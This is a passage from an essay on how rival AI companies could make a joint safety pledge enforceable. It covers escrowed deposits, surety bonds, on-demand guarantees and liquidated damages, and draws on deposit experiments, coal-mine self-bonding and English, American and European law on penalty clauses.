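Depositing shares partly solves the problem of making the deposit large enough. If cheating doubled A's value, the shares in escrow would double in value too, while a cash deposit would stay the same. But if A issues new shares for the deposit, forfeiting them dilutes its existing shareholders, and the executives who decided to cheat lose only in proportion to what they own. If the forfeited shares go to A's rivals, those rivals would own part of a competitor, which competition authorities tend to dislike.

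Of the assets a company could place in escrow, chips come closest to the sanction in the race that Han and colleagues simulated, because losing a large part of its computing power would slow the company down. The company can also keep using the chips until it breaches its pledge, so escrowing them costs it much less than leaving money idle.

They would also be hard to arrange. The host would have to be a government that A could not easily influence and that the other companies trusted not to seize the chips on a pretext. A would be running its most valuable models on machines under that government's control, which is a security risk even if everyone behaves well. An American company might also need its own government's permission to send advanced chips to such a country. The custodian would need to cut A off quickly, because A could move its work to other data centres during a long notice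 period.

Model weights are a poor deposit for a pledge about safety. The custodian could punish a company that broke its pledge only by giving its weights to rivals or publishing them, which would spread a powerful model just when the company had shown that it could not be trusted to go slowly. The threat would hardly be credible, since the other signatories would probably prefer to waive the penalty. If a thief copied the weights from the custodian, getting them back would be of little use because the thief could keep a copy. Theft of a cash deposit would at worst cost the companies their money.

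### Deposits in theory and in the laboratory

Most research on refundable deposits concerns public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for them. Economists usually have the climate in mind, but a joint slowdown has a similar structure.

In Gerber and Wichardt's mechanism, every player first chooses whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all of them pay, they then decide how much to contribute, and only those who contribute their full agreed share get their deposits back. If anyone refuses, the institution returns all the deposits and each player contributes whatever it likes.

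Let a be a player's cost of contributing one unit, b its benefit from each unit that anyone contributes, and c its agreed share. The deposit has to exceed (a − b)c, which is what the player saves by contributing nothing. Suppose four players each agree to contribute 10, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. If all contribute, each spends 10 and receives 20, for a net gain of 10. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute gains 15, which is 5 more. Losing a deposit of more than 5 would therefore leave that player worse off than contributing. Refusing to pay the deposit also leaves a player worse off, because then nobody has a reason to contribute and everyone ends up with zero.

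The scheme depends heavily on the requirement that everyone join. No player can stay out and still enjoy what the others provide, so each must choose between the whole agreement and none. The requirement also gives each player a veto. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009), the journal version, keeps this requirement.

In the 2007 version, Gerber and Wichardt also show that a small fee complicates matters. If the institution keeps 5% of every deposit even when the agreement fails, the deposit in the example has to exceed about 5.26, and there are two stable outcomes, one where everyone pays and one where nobody does. Nobody paying is stable because a player who expects another to refuse would lose the fee for nothing. AI companies could avoid much of this by paying the custodian's fee only after all the deposits had arrived. Players also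 need enough money for both the deposit and the contribution, so a company that spends almost all its cash on data centres might be willing to wait but unable to fund a large deposit.

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tests a mechanism of this kind in laboratory experiments. Participants chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before deciding what to contribute to a public good. If enough of them joined, the members contributed, and those who complied got their deposits back. If too few joined, members got an immediate refund and the whole group played an ordinary voluntary contribution game.

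When the agreement required everybody to join, the groups together earned almost as much as the game allowed. When it required only some of them to join, deposits were far less effective and in some cases disruptive. Free riding is a plausible reason, since participants who stay out get the benefit without the cost, and each may hope that others will join instead.

That contrast matters more for AI companies than the success does. A pact of four companies, or of the six that signed the White House Accord, would leave out other developers, especially those in China. The experiment suggests that deposits could make members keep their word without producing much of a slowdown. The four could make the pact conditional on more rivals joining, but then any one of those rivals could block it.

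A later experiment had more hopeful results. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) made the benefits of the public good uncertain and also tested deposits too small to deter cheating. The agreement remained highly effective under uncertainty, and they conclude that even the small deposits help people coordinate.

This does not fit the models, in which a stake smaller than the gain from cheating has no effect. The most likely explanation is that some participants wanted to cooperate as long as others did, and seeing the others pay reassured them. A small deposit might also reassure a company that fears a catastrophe and mainly needs assurance that its rivals will cooperate. It would do little to stop a company that intended to carry on regardless, which could accept losing the deposit in exchange for a lead.

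Laboratory experiments also leave out most of what makes the AI case difficult. The organisers know who contributed, so false alarms and hidden breaches do not arise unless they build them in. The organisers also hold the deposits themselves, and no participant can sue, bribe or hack them. Participants usually play for modest sums, know the payoffs in advance and get their refunds within the hour, while A would be weighing a deposit against a lead whose value nobody can calculate. Participants who cheat lose their own earnings, whereas an executive who breaks a pledge mostly risks shareholders' money and may become famous for the resulting model.

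## Performance bonds and bank guarantees

Company A goes without a deposit of 12 for about five months, even if it keeps its pledge. A performance bond lets A keep most of that money, because a surety, usually an insurance company, guarantees A's promise to the beneficiaries, B, C and D.

Insurers sell most of these bonds, but a bond differs from ordinary insurance because the surety normally makes the company sign an indemnity, a promise to repay whatever the surety pays out. A home insurer doesn't ask the owner of a burnt-down house for the money back, because it expects some houses to burn and charges all its customers enough to cover them. A surety hopes to lose nothing. The indemnity puts A's own money at stake. Without it, A could break its pledge and lose only the premium, which it would have paid anyway.

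### The cost to A and the risk of a dispute

Suppose the surety charges 1% a year and asks A for cash collateral worth half the bond. As in the escrow example, A could earn 10% a year elsewhere and the collateral earns 4%. Over 150 days, a bond of 12 then costs A about 0.05 in premium and 0.15 in tied-up collateral, a total of 0.20, compared with about 0.30 for the escrow deposit. If the surety wanted collateral for the full sum, the bond would cost about 0.35 and A would do better with escrow. With half collateral and a premium of 3% a year, the bond and escrow would cost the same. So a bond mainly saves money for a company whose credit is good enough that the surety asks for little collateral.

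That saving leaves the beneficiaries with a less certain claim. A surety will investigate before it pays, partly because A may refuse to reimburse it for a claim that the surety should have rejected. The surety can also generally use any defence that A has. A's pledge is conditional, binding A only while the others keep theirs, so the surety can ask B, C and D to show that none of them cheated first. The proof is in their computer logs, which they may not want a rival's guarantor to read.

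Delay also weakens the threat. If A pays 12 two years late, without interest, the payment costs it only about 9.9 in today's terms, discounted at 10% a year. That is less than 10.7, the smallest stake that deterred a breach in the worked example.

### Guarantees that pay on a document

An on-demand guarantee, which Americans usually call a standby letter of credit, avoids most of this argument. The bank pays when the beneficiary presents whatever document the guarantee names, without asking whether A broke its pledge. It then collects the money from A and, as with escrow, leaves A to sue if the claim was wrong.

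Courts can require a bank to pay on a guarantee even when the buyer claiming the money has not kept its side of the contract. In *Edward Owen Engineering v Barclays Bank International* (1978), an English firm had agreed to put up greenhouses in Libya, with a guarantee for a tenth of the price. The buyer never arranged payment as the contract required, so the firm withdrew, but the buyer claimed the guarantee money anyway. The English Court of Appeal held that Barclays had to pay, since only clear fraud that the bank knew about would have excused it.

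The document that triggers payment is often just the beneficiary's own statement that the other side has defaulted. Among rival AI companies that would be reckless, because B could take 12 from A by writing a letter. The guarantee should instead pay only on a signed finding of breach from the adjudicator. The bank would then not have to judge anything about AI, and wrongful payouts would be about as common as the adjudicator's mistakes. A would pay a fee and use up some of its credit with the bank, but its cash would not be tied up. For a company with good credit, this is probably the best of the guarantor-backed options because it is nearly as fast as escrow.

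### What a surety would need before signing

A surety would want to know exactly what counts as breaking the pledge. Sureties are used to precise terms in fields such as American coal mining, where companies must restore the land they have dug up. West Virginia requires at least 500 woody plants per acre, from at least five species of tree, on land that is to become forest, according to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. An inspector can't check a pledge against "helping to build the next model" by counting, as they can with trees. A surety would therefore probably insist on the kind of observable substitute that Schelling recommends, such as a ban on running the new model on a named set of computers.

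The surety would also look for a record of past defaults. Sureties have long records for building contracts and lose fairly little on them. *Quarterly Countrywide Surety Top 100 Writers* (2025), from the trade association SFAA, puts the losses of the 100 largest groups at 20.7% of the premiums they earned in the first nine months of 2025. AI pledges have no comparable record. How companies treated their earlier voluntary promises is a poor guide, because they lost little by breaking them. With only a handful of customers, a surety that charged one too little could not make up the loss on a thousand others. It might well demand full collateral, in which case A might as well use escrow.

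A cap on the surety's loss is the easiest requirement to meet, because every bond states a maximum. But many bonds cover only the loss that the beneficiary can prove, and B would struggle to prove how much it lost from A's 60-day head start. The bond could instead make the whole sum payable on any breach, but then it would have to be valid under the law on penalties. A surety can sometimes limit its loss by doing the promised work itself. Coal regulators, for example, may let a surety restore a mine instead of paying. But a surety could not complete A's 90-day wait once A had started using the model.

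Of these requirements, AI companies best meet the last, which is having assets that a surety can recover from. Builders usually default because they have run out of money, so their indemnities are worth little. Gallagher's *Surety Mid-Year Market Update 2026* (2026), a broker's report on the British market, says that the insolvency of one contractor, Ardmore, could cost sureties up to £100 million, and that sureties had been asking for tighter indemnities. A company that breaks an AI pledge to get ahead can normally still pay, and may be richer than before. The risky customer is a struggling developer that breaks its pledge to catch up, fails anyway and can't repay.

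### What a price or a refusal reveals

A bond is appealing partly because the surety, an outside party, has to study the pledge and risk money on it. If the surety refuses or charges a high premium, rivals and the public learn something they would not have learned from the company's own statements.

This argument works better for the wording of the pledge than for the companies' honesty. If several sureties turn down all four companies, the text is probably too vague or the sum too large, which is useful to learn before anyone signs. But a surety that can recover what it pays loses money only if the company breaks its pledge and also can't repay. If a surety thinks a rich company has a 40% chance of forfeiting its bond but only a 1% chance of being unable to repay, its expected loss is 0.4% of the bond. For a poorer company with a 5% chance of forfeiting and a 20% chance of being unable to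 repay, the expected loss is 1%, so the more trustworthy company would pay the higher premium.

Coal mining offers similar evidence. Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'* reports a landowners' and environmental group's view that surety bonds seemed to be available at relatively low prices, and that the companies still avoiding them could afford them because their credit ratings were good. This judgement concerns the companies' finances, not how carefully they would restore a mine.

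A surety that bore part of the loss itself would also have to consider A's honesty. If it agreed to recover only nine-tenths of any payment on a bond of 12, A would still owe 10.8 after a breach, just above the 10.7 needed to deter one, and the surety would risk losing 1.2. It would want at least 0.12 for carrying that risk if it thought it had a 10% chance of paying, and at least 0.60 if it thought the chance was 50%. The surety would then gain whenever the adjudicator cleared A, while a buyer of the right to A's forfeited money, in Abramowicz and Ayres's scheme, would gain when the adjudicator found a breach.

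### How much sureties can carry

The 100 largest surety groups wrote about $8.84 billion in premiums between January and September 2025, according to SFAA, whose total includes Canada and some other foreign business. Premiums are the price of the guarantees, and the sums guaranteed are much larger. Still, a single payout of $10 billion would exceed that total, and the surety would have to pay it before recovering anything from the company that defaulted.

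U.S. Treasury's *Department Circular 570* (2026), in effect from 1 August 2026, is a better guide to the size of a single bond. It covers the sureties whose bonds federal agencies may accept. Treasury examines their accounts each year and sets each surety a per-bond limit based on its surplus, which is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. A surety may write a larger bond if it passes the excess to reinsurers or shares it with other companies.

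The U.S. Treasury's *List of Certified Companies* (2024) gives limits ranging from less than $50 million for many sureties to $21.9 billion for National Indemnity, a Berkshire Hathaway company. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company had a limit of $1.9 billion and Nationwide Mutual $1.8 billion. These limits govern federal bonds, so they wouldn't bind a private agreement between AI companies, but they suggest how much one surety can prudently risk on one bond. A $5 billion bond would be possible, but most sureties could take only part of it.

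Treasury's limit applies to each bond separately, so one surety could back all four companies with large bonds at the same time. The condition in the pledge gives the surety some protection, because a known breach by company A releases the others. It would face several claims at once only if several companies had cheated in secret.

Sureties can probably afford to try something new. Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End* puts their 2024 net profit margin at 45.6%, the highest since 2014. That profit comes largely from construction, though, and sureties might see little reason to guarantee a promise if they can't check whether it is kept. AM Best's *Infrastructure Projects Spur Growth and Help Fuel Profits for U.S. Surety Insurers* forecasts that data centres will bring them more business. A surety may therefore soon guarantee that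 a builder will finish A's data centre, which is far easier to check than what A does inside it.

### Coal companies that vouched for themselves

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies in the United States to regrade and replant the land they mine and to meet standards for the water that leaves it. Meeting these obligations becomes expensive just as the mine stops earning money, so each company must also provide a bond or other financial guarantee large enough for the regulator to finish the job if the company does not.

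GAO found that regulators held guarantees worth about $10.2 billion in 2017. Surety bonds made up $7.8 billion, and collateral such as cash and letters of credit made up $1.2 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion consisted of "self-bonds", in which a company promised to pay the costs itself, without a surety or collateral.

The law let each state choose whether to accept self-bonds, but only from companies with a history of solvency. A company had to have a credit rating of A or better, a net worth of at least $10 million, or at least $20 million of fixed assets in the United States. Its self-bonds could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the country. These tests were weaker than they sound because the accounts that companies submitted described the past, and regulators did not have to see the finances of a parent company that might take money out of its subsidiary. A state might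 also not know how much a company had self-bonded elsewhere, which made the one-quarter limit hard to check.

After the coal market fell, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the country's largest producers, filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016 with a combined $2 billion or so of self-bonds. In 2015 Wyoming had found Alpha too weak to go on vouching for itself and ordered the company to provide another kind of guarantee for the $411 million it had self-bonded there, but Alpha went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it keep mining with no valid guarantee, because a working mine seemed more likely to pay for its own clean-up than a closed one. In return, Wyoming got a priority claim of $61 million in case of liquidation, about 15% of what Alpha had promised.

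Alpha replaced its self-bond as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the order. By October 2017 all three companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so the public did not end up paying the $2 billion. But the public carried the risk when the companies were weakest, and the regulator that could have stopped Alpha's mining judged that doing so would make things worse. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds.

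If AI companies agree on fixed damages with no deposit or guarantor behind them, the agreement is effectively a self-bond. That may be enough for Google or Meta, but a developer that depends on its next funding round could pass a financial test one year and fail it the next.

Some states also run bond pools. Coal companies post bonds for less than the full cost of restoration and pay into a common fund, usually through a fee on each ton of coal, which the state can use to restore land that a member abandons. Pools are a sensible way to fund restoration, but they would do little to make an AI company keep its pledge, because most of the money lost after a breach would belong to the other members.

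Even guarantees from outside parties did not always cover the cost of the required restoration. Companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. GAO reports that, excluding bond pools, the money was enough in about 52% of cases and fell short in about 22%, and regulators had not yet determined the outcome in the other 26%. The guarantee was therefore large enough in roughly 70% of the cases they had settled.

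The reasons officials gave for the shortfalls would also apply to AI. Some companies had mined in ways their approved plans did not describe. Others had caused water pollution that their guarantees did not cover. Regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the initial guarantee includes nothing for it. By the time the pollution appears, the mine may be close to shutting down and the company short of money. In Utah, a regulator asked a company to add $195,000 to its $445,000 guarantee, but the company had already stopped mining and gone bankrupt, and it never paid.

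Coal regulators had to estimate clean-up costs, which is easier than estimating what a company would gain by breaking an AI pledge.

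## Agreed damages and the rule against penalties

The four companies could agree in their contract on the compensation due for a breach. These liquidated damages require neither a custodian nor a surety. Building contracts often set a sum for each week the work runs late, so both sides know in advance what a delay will cost.

Courts enforce most bargains without asking whether they are fair, but they make an exception for penalties. This makes it harder to deter cheating with money, because the sum needed depends on what a company would gain by cheating, while judges mostly look at what the other side would lose or has a legitimate interest in protecting.

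### The penal bond

In the UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption traced the rule against penalties back to the penal bond, a sealed promise to pay a large sum that lapsed if the debtor met a condition. Suppose a carpenter gives a farmer a £200 bond that lapses if the carpenter finishes a barn by midsummer. He finishes late, and the delay costs the farmer £30. The farmer could sue for the £200 as a debt, without proving any loss. Creditors were using bonds in this way by the early 16th century, and the common law courts enforced them as written.

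The Court of Chancery, which applied a separate body of rules called equity, thought that the parties had meant the £200 only as security. It stopped the farmer from collecting that sum if the carpenter paid the farmer's actual loss, with interest and costs. But in 1720 Lord Macclesfield, sitting in Chancery, refused relief against a forfeiture that the parties had never meant as compensation.

Parliament then brought the common law courts into line. A 1696 statute let a creditor suing on a bond have the actual damages assessed, and the debtor could stop enforcement by paying them. A 1705 statute let the debtor pay the actual loss, interest and costs into court as a defence. By the end of the 18th century judges treated these procedures as compulsory, so the farmer could no longer get more than his £30 plus interest and costs.

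During the 19th century penal bonds fell out of use, and judges turned to sums that the parties had fixed as damages. They treated these sums more strictly than they had treated bonds. They accepted that the parties had meant what they wrote, but refused to enforce a penalty because punishing a breach was against public policy. English judges still decide whether a sum is a penalty based on the circumstances when the parties agreed it. If the sum is a penalty, the whole clause fails and the injured party has to prove its loss and claim ordinary damages.

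### Five pounds a tyre

For a century the leading case was *Dunlop Pneumatic Tyre Co., Ltd. v. New Garage and Motor, Ltd* (1915), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the country. Dunlop sold tyres to a garage at a discount. In return the garage promised, among other things, not to sell to private customers below Dunlop's list price, and to pay £5 for every tyre, cover or tube it sold or offered in breach of the agreement. The garage then sold below the list price. A court official assessed the damages at £250, but the Court of Appeal called the £5 a penalty and awarded £2. The House of Lords upheld the clause.

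Lord Dunedin offered four tests that might help in such cases:

- A sum is a penalty if it is extravagant beside the greatest loss that anyone could conceivably prove.
- If the breach consists only of failing to pay money, a sum larger than the missing payment is a penalty.
- If the same lump sum is due for serious and trifling breaches alike, judges presume that it is a penalty, but the presumption can be rebutted.
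- A sum can be a genuine estimate even when the loss is almost impossible to estimate precisely, because that is when parties are most likely to want to settle the figure themselves.

Dunlop won largely because of the last point. The garage had already paid for the tyres, so a cut-price sale cost Dunlop nothing directly. But Dunlop feared that undercutting would spread and disrupt its whole system of dealers, and nobody could say how much of that damage one sale would cause. Lord Atkinson accepted that the garage might owe £5 for selling a tube a shilling too cheaply, because Dunlop's interest in preventing undercutting was much larger than the shilling. An agreement to keep up resale prices would be unlawful today, but the reasoning about damages has survived.

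Lord Dunedin also said that the parties' label does not decide whether a sum is a penalty. In the *Clydebank* case a decade earlier, the House of Lords had upheld a charge of £500 a week for the late delivery of ships, although the contract called it a "penalty".

### The English test since 2015

Later judges came to treat Lord Dunedin's suggestions almost as a statute, which caused problems for contracts more complicated than a garage's order for tyres. The UK Supreme Court reconsidered the rule in two appeals heard together, one about a company sale and the other about a parking charge.

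In 2008 Talal El Makdessi and a partner sold 47.4% of the Middle East's largest advertising and marketing group to Cavendish, a company in the WPP group. The sellers would get $65.5 million in any event and up to $147.5 million in total, depending on later profits. Much of the group's value was goodwill that depended on the two men's relationships with clients, so both promised not to compete. A seller who broke that promise would lose his share of the later instalments, and Cavendish could buy his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill.

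Makdessi then kept doing unpaid work for a competitor. Under the contract this cost him up to $44.2 million in instalments alone. The group's holding company had a separate claim against him for breaching his duties as a director, and settled it for $500,000. The Court of Appeal held that both clauses were penalties, but the Supreme Court upheld them.

Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption set out the test in a joint judgment, with which Lord Carnwath agreed. A clause is a penalty only if it is a secondary obligation that imposes a detriment on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in enforcing the primary obligation.

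A primary obligation is what a party has promised to do, and a secondary obligation arises when that party breaks the promise. Suppose a contract obliges a supplier to deliver on Monday and to pay £1,000 if it doesn't. The £1,000 is a secondary obligation, so a judge can ask whether it is excessive. If the supplier is instead free not to deliver, but owes £1,000 if it doesn't, the £1,000 is a primary obligation and the rule against penalties does not apply. Judges look at the substance of the deal and can ignore a misleading label, but Neuberger and Sumption accepted that the answer may still depend on how the contract is drafted.

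They treated the later instalments as part of the price, which the sellers earned by staying loyal as well as handing over their shares. On that view Makdessi had not paid a penalty, because he had failed to earn the money. They reached a similar conclusion about the forced sale of his shares. They also found that Cavendish had a legitimate interest in both clauses that went well beyond compensation, since the business was worth much less to Cavendish if it could not trust the sellers, even if a particular breach had cost it little.

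In the parking case, the sum was plainly secondary. Barry Beavis left his car for two hours and 56 minutes in a retail park in Chelmsford, where signs announced free parking for up to two hours and an £85 charge for breaking the rules. ParkingEye, which ran the car park, admitted that it had lost nothing and that the £85 was not an estimate of damages. It still won because the charge served two legitimate interests, keeping spaces free for shoppers and paying for the scheme. ParkingEye could not have charged whatever it liked, but £85 was not far above what local authorities charged, and was below the £100 beyond which its trade association required a justification.

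In England, a sum can therefore be meant to deter breach, and exceed any provable loss, without being a penalty. It must still protect an interest in performance, because punishment for its own sake is not a proper interest. Neuberger and Sumption added a strong initial presumption in favour of terms negotiated by well-advised parties of similar bargaining power, which could help large AI companies.

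Australian judges have applied the rule against penalties more widely. In 2012 the High Court of Australia held that it could apply to bank charges for bounced cheques, even though the customers had not broken their contracts. Neuberger and Sumption declined to follow that decision because it would let judges review the terms of the bargain itself, not only the remedies for breaking it.

### Reasonable estimates in the United States

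American contract law varies by state, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the common law. Under section 356(1), parties may fix damages only at an amount that is reasonable given the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty.

Section 356(2) keeps the old rule on penal bonds. If a bond sets a sum as a penalty for failing to meet its condition, the beneficiary cannot recover the part that exceeds its loss. If a performance bond backing an AI pledge required full payment on any breach, whatever the damage, it could be unenforceable beyond the actual loss.

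The section has no counterpart to the English idea of a legitimate interest beyond compensation, so ParkingEye would probably have lost under it. *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co* (1985), which the Seventh Circuit decided under Illinois law, shows how strictly a court can compare agreed damages with loss. Lake River agreed to bag and distribute an abrasive powder that Carborundum made for steelmaking, and bought an $89,000 bagging system to do so. To be sure of recovering that cost and making a profit, it had Carborundum guarantee at least 22,500 tons over three years, worth about $533,000. If Carborundum sent less, it would still pay the bagging price for the shortfall. Demand for steel collapsed, Carborundum sent 12,000 tons, and Lake River claimed the remaining $241,000.

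Judge Richard Posner calculated what Lake River could have expected to earn if Carborundum had stopped at various points. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

| Share of the contract completed | Paid for bagging | Lake River's costs | Due under the clause | Lake River's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, so no breach | 533 | 426 | 0 | 107 |
| 90% | 480 | 392 | 53 | 141 |
| 55%, roughly what happened | 293 | 274 | 241 | 260 |
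| None | 0 | 89 | 533 | 444 |

A breach always left Lake River better off than performance, because the clause did not subtract the bagging costs that Lake River saved. Under Illinois law, agreed damages had to be a reasonable estimate, made at the time of contracting, of a loss that would be hard to measure later, and Illinois courts treated doubtful clauses as penalties. Posner's court struck the clause down and sent the case back for ordinary damages, which on his figures would come to a little under $90,000. He contrasted it with a clause that docked a teacher 4% of his salary for resigning during the school year, which an Illinois court had upheld because the sum was modest and the school's loss was hard to measure.

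Courts can uphold large agreed sums when the loss is uncertain enough. In *Brazen v. Bell Atlantic Corporation* (1997), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the termination fees in a merger agreement between two telephone companies, Bell Atlantic and NYNEX. Each had agreed to pay the other $200 million if the deal fell through in certain ways after a rival bid had appeared, and another $350 million if it completed a competing deal within 18 months. A Bell Atlantic shareholder had argued that the $550 million was a penalty that would push shareholders into approving the merger.

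The court upheld the fee. Under Delaware's test, damages must be uncertain and the agreed amount reasonable, and an amount fails only if it is unconscionable or has no rational relation to any loss a party might conceivably suffer. The more uncertain the loss, the easier it is to show that the amount is reasonable. The loss here was uncertain because a new telecommunications law had set off a wave of mergers, and nobody could calculate what each company would lose by missing other opportunities while it waited for this one. The fee was about 2% of Bell Atlantic's market value of $28 billion, in line with fees that Delaware courts had accepted.

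The $550 million fee in *Brazen* is a substantial sum even for AI companies. But it compensated for a lost business opportunity, a kind of loss that judges know how to recognise. The lower court had doubted that this was a liquidated damages case, since the fee was triggered mainly by the end of the merger agreement, not by a breach. The Supreme Court applied the liquidated damages test largely because the companies had described the fee as liquidated damages in their contract.

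### Deposits

Paying in advance changes who has to sue, but it does not by itself take the money outside the rule against penalties. The Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, ruled on this in a 1993 case from Jamaica, *Workers Trust & Merchant Bank Ltd v Dojap Investments Ltd*, reported in the Estates Gazette. Dojap bought a property at auction for 11.5 million Jamaican dollars, paid a 25% deposit and had 14 days to pay the rest. It missed the deadline and offered the full balance with interest a week later. The seller, a bank, had already cancelled the sale, and it claimed the deposit.

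Forfeiting money held as security for a promise is normally a penalty unless the sum is a genuine estimate of loss. Deposits on land are an exception, which the Privy Council called anomalous. The exception comes from the ancient custom of buyers handing over "earnest money" or a ring to show they were serious. The long-standing customary deposit was 10%, and a seller who wanted more had to show special circumstances. Jamaican banks commonly asked for between 15% and 50%, but the Privy Council would not let powerful sellers avoid the rule by routinely demanding more.

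The Jamaican Court of Appeal had let the bank keep 10% and return the rest. The Privy Council ordered the bank to repay the entire deposit with 12% interest, less any loss it could prove, because the bank had never asked for a reasonable deposit. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *2024 SGCA 48* (2024) takes the same approach. Judges assess a deposit as of the day of the contract, and the recipient cannot keep part of an unreasonable one. Neuberger and Sumption thought that an obligation to transfer non-cash assets for nothing, or for less than they are worth, could also be a penalty.

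### Judges who reduce the sum

In France and Germany a judge can usually lower an excessive agreed sum without striking it out. Under the French code of 1804, a judge could award neither more nor less than the agreed sum until a law of 1975 relaxed the rule, according to texts collected by Criminocorpus, a French legal history site.

Under *Article 1231-5 of the French Civil Code*, a judge may reduce an agreed sum that is manifestly excessive, or raise one that is derisory, even if neither party asks. If the debtor has performed part of the promise, the judge may also reduce the sum in proportion to the benefit the creditor received. Companies cannot contract out of either power.

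German law leaves more to the parties. Under section 343 of the Civil Code, a court can reduce a disproportionately high penalty to a reasonable amount if the debtor applies. The court must consider every legitimate interest of the creditor, including non-financial ones, which resembles the English test of 2015. But section 348 of the Commercial Code (HGB) removes this protection from merchants who promise a penalty in the course of business, on the assumption that they can look after themselves. More general rules, such as the one against immoral bargains, still apply.

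European countries also differ on whether the agreed sum limits what a creditor can recover. In some, a creditor that can prove a larger loss can recover only the agreed sum unless the contract provides otherwise. In Germany and Austria, the creditor can also claim the difference, according to *Penalty Clauses*, an entry in a Max Planck encyclopedia of European private law.

Suppose a contract sets a penalty of 100 for a breach that causes a provable loss of 20, and the judge would have accepted 60. In England or the United States, the creditor gets 20. A French judge might award about 60, and a German merchant would probably owe the full 100. Companies that sign under English or American law therefore have a reason to choose a figure well below the most they think a court would allow, because if it is even slightly too high, they could recover only their actual loss.

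### Is the rule worth having?

The economic case for the rule is that breaking a contract can leave one party better off and the other no worse off. Posner illustrated this idea, known as efficient breach, in the Seventh Circuit case. Suppose a breach would cost one party $12,000 and earn the other an extra $20,000. If the party in breach pays $12,000 in compensation, it still gains $8,000 and the other party loses nothing. A penalty of $25,000 would prevent the breach, and the $8,000 gain would be lost. Compensation alone is enough to deter breaches that do more harm than good.

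Posner argued that a company may need to accept a penalty to make its promise believable, and that some worthwhile contracts would not be made without one. He added that companies will weigh the risk of blocking an efficient breach before they agree to the clause. He called the rule against penalties paternalistic at best and thought it odd for courts to protect large corporations in this way, but as a federal judge applying Illinois law, he had to follow it. Gergen, writing in the Indiana Law Journal, cites a 1979 book in which Posner and Anthony Kronman had already called the ban "least defensible from an economic point of view".

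The efficient breach argument also leaves out the possibility of a settlement. With a $25,000 penalty, the party wanting to break the contract could offer $16,000 to be released from it, and each side would gain $4,000 compared with performance. If the parties can bargain easily, the penalty mainly affects how they split the profit. Such a settlement is harmless in an ordinary sale, but Schelling saw the same kind of private release as a weakness in bets. The combined $8,000 gain is a gain to society only if nobody outside the contract suffers, and the public would have a large interest in an AI safety pledge.

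Defenders of the rule can reply that nobody is stopping companies from agreeing to penalties or paying them. *Power of Contract and Agreed Remedies*, by the legal scholar Ian Macneil (1962), distinguishes freedom of contract (being left alone to make promises) from power of contract (getting the state to impose sanctions when somebody breaks one). A company that sues for a penalty is relying on power of contract, and the state may reasonably limit the help it gives. This reply works better against the complaint that the rule violates freedom than against Posner, because anyone who sues over a contract is asking for the state's help, and judges usually give it.

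Neuberger and Sumption doubted that English courts would create the rule today. They kept it because it is long established, because nearly every major Western legal system has some version of it, and because English consumer legislation does not cover small businesses and professionals who may be just as vulnerable as consumers. These are not strong reasons to protect a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from a penalty it agreed to.

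Compensation also deters less when a promise is easy to break in secret. Suppose the victim in Posner's example discovers only half of all breaches. Damages of $12,000 then cost the other party $6,000 on average, so it would break the contract for a gain of $7,000 even though the victim loses $12,000. An agreed sum of $24,000 would bring the average cost back to $12,000, but a judge who compared that sum with the $12,000 loss from a single breach might well call it a penalty.

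## Whether courts would enforce a penalty between AI companies

Suppose the four companies agree that any company that breaks the 90-day wait owes the other three 12 in total, the same sum as the escrow deposit. A uses its model to work on the successor on day 30, the adjudicator finds a breach, and A refuses to pay because it considers the 12 a penalty. The companies chose 12 because A could gain 10 by cheating. But a judge in England or the United States would mainly consider what B, C and D stood to lose, or what interest they had in A's restraint.

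### What the other three companies lose

B's most obvious loss is market position. By starting 60 days early, A may release its next model up to 60 days earlier, and some of B's customers will switch permanently. How many depends on how good the model is, how soon B can match it, and whether A's lead grows as its models speed up its research. B's economists could honestly estimate the loss at several billion dollars, while A's could honestly estimate it at almost nothing.

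The cost of B's own wait seems easier to measure, but B probably can't add it to the claim. Damages for breach of contract normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, and B would still have waited. B could claim the wasted cost of waiting instead of its lost profits, but probably not both. That cost may also be small, because B waits only after finishing a strong model of its own and is free to stop waiting as soon as it learns of A's breach.

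A large agreed sum is easier to defend if A's gain comes at its rivals' expense. If A takes the whole 10 from B, C and D, they lose about 10 and a sum of 12 looks reasonable. If 4 of the 10 comes from new customers or from developers outside the pact, the three lose only 6, and 12 is twice their loss. If the adjudicator punishes only 40% of breaches and raises false alarms against 5% of honest companies, the stake needed to outweigh A's net gain of 8 is 8/(0.40 − 0.05), or about 22.9, nearly four times the rivals' loss of 6. A judge may not accept a sum raised that far to make up for undetected breaches.

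The difficulty of predicting losses helps the companies defend an agreed sum, as it helped Dunlop with its tyres and Bell Atlantic with its merger fee. They could ask economists to estimate a range of losses before they sign, since judges look mainly at what the parties could expect when they signed. A sum within that range would be fairly safe from being struck down, even under American law.

Such an estimate would leave out most of the harm the pledge is meant to prevent. If A's hurried successor helped criminals shut down hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would be harmed. B, C and D could not normally recover damages for that harm, because damages compensate the party that received the promise for its own losses. A judge could therefore find a sum extravagant compared with the companies' losses even if it was tiny compared with the risk to the public.

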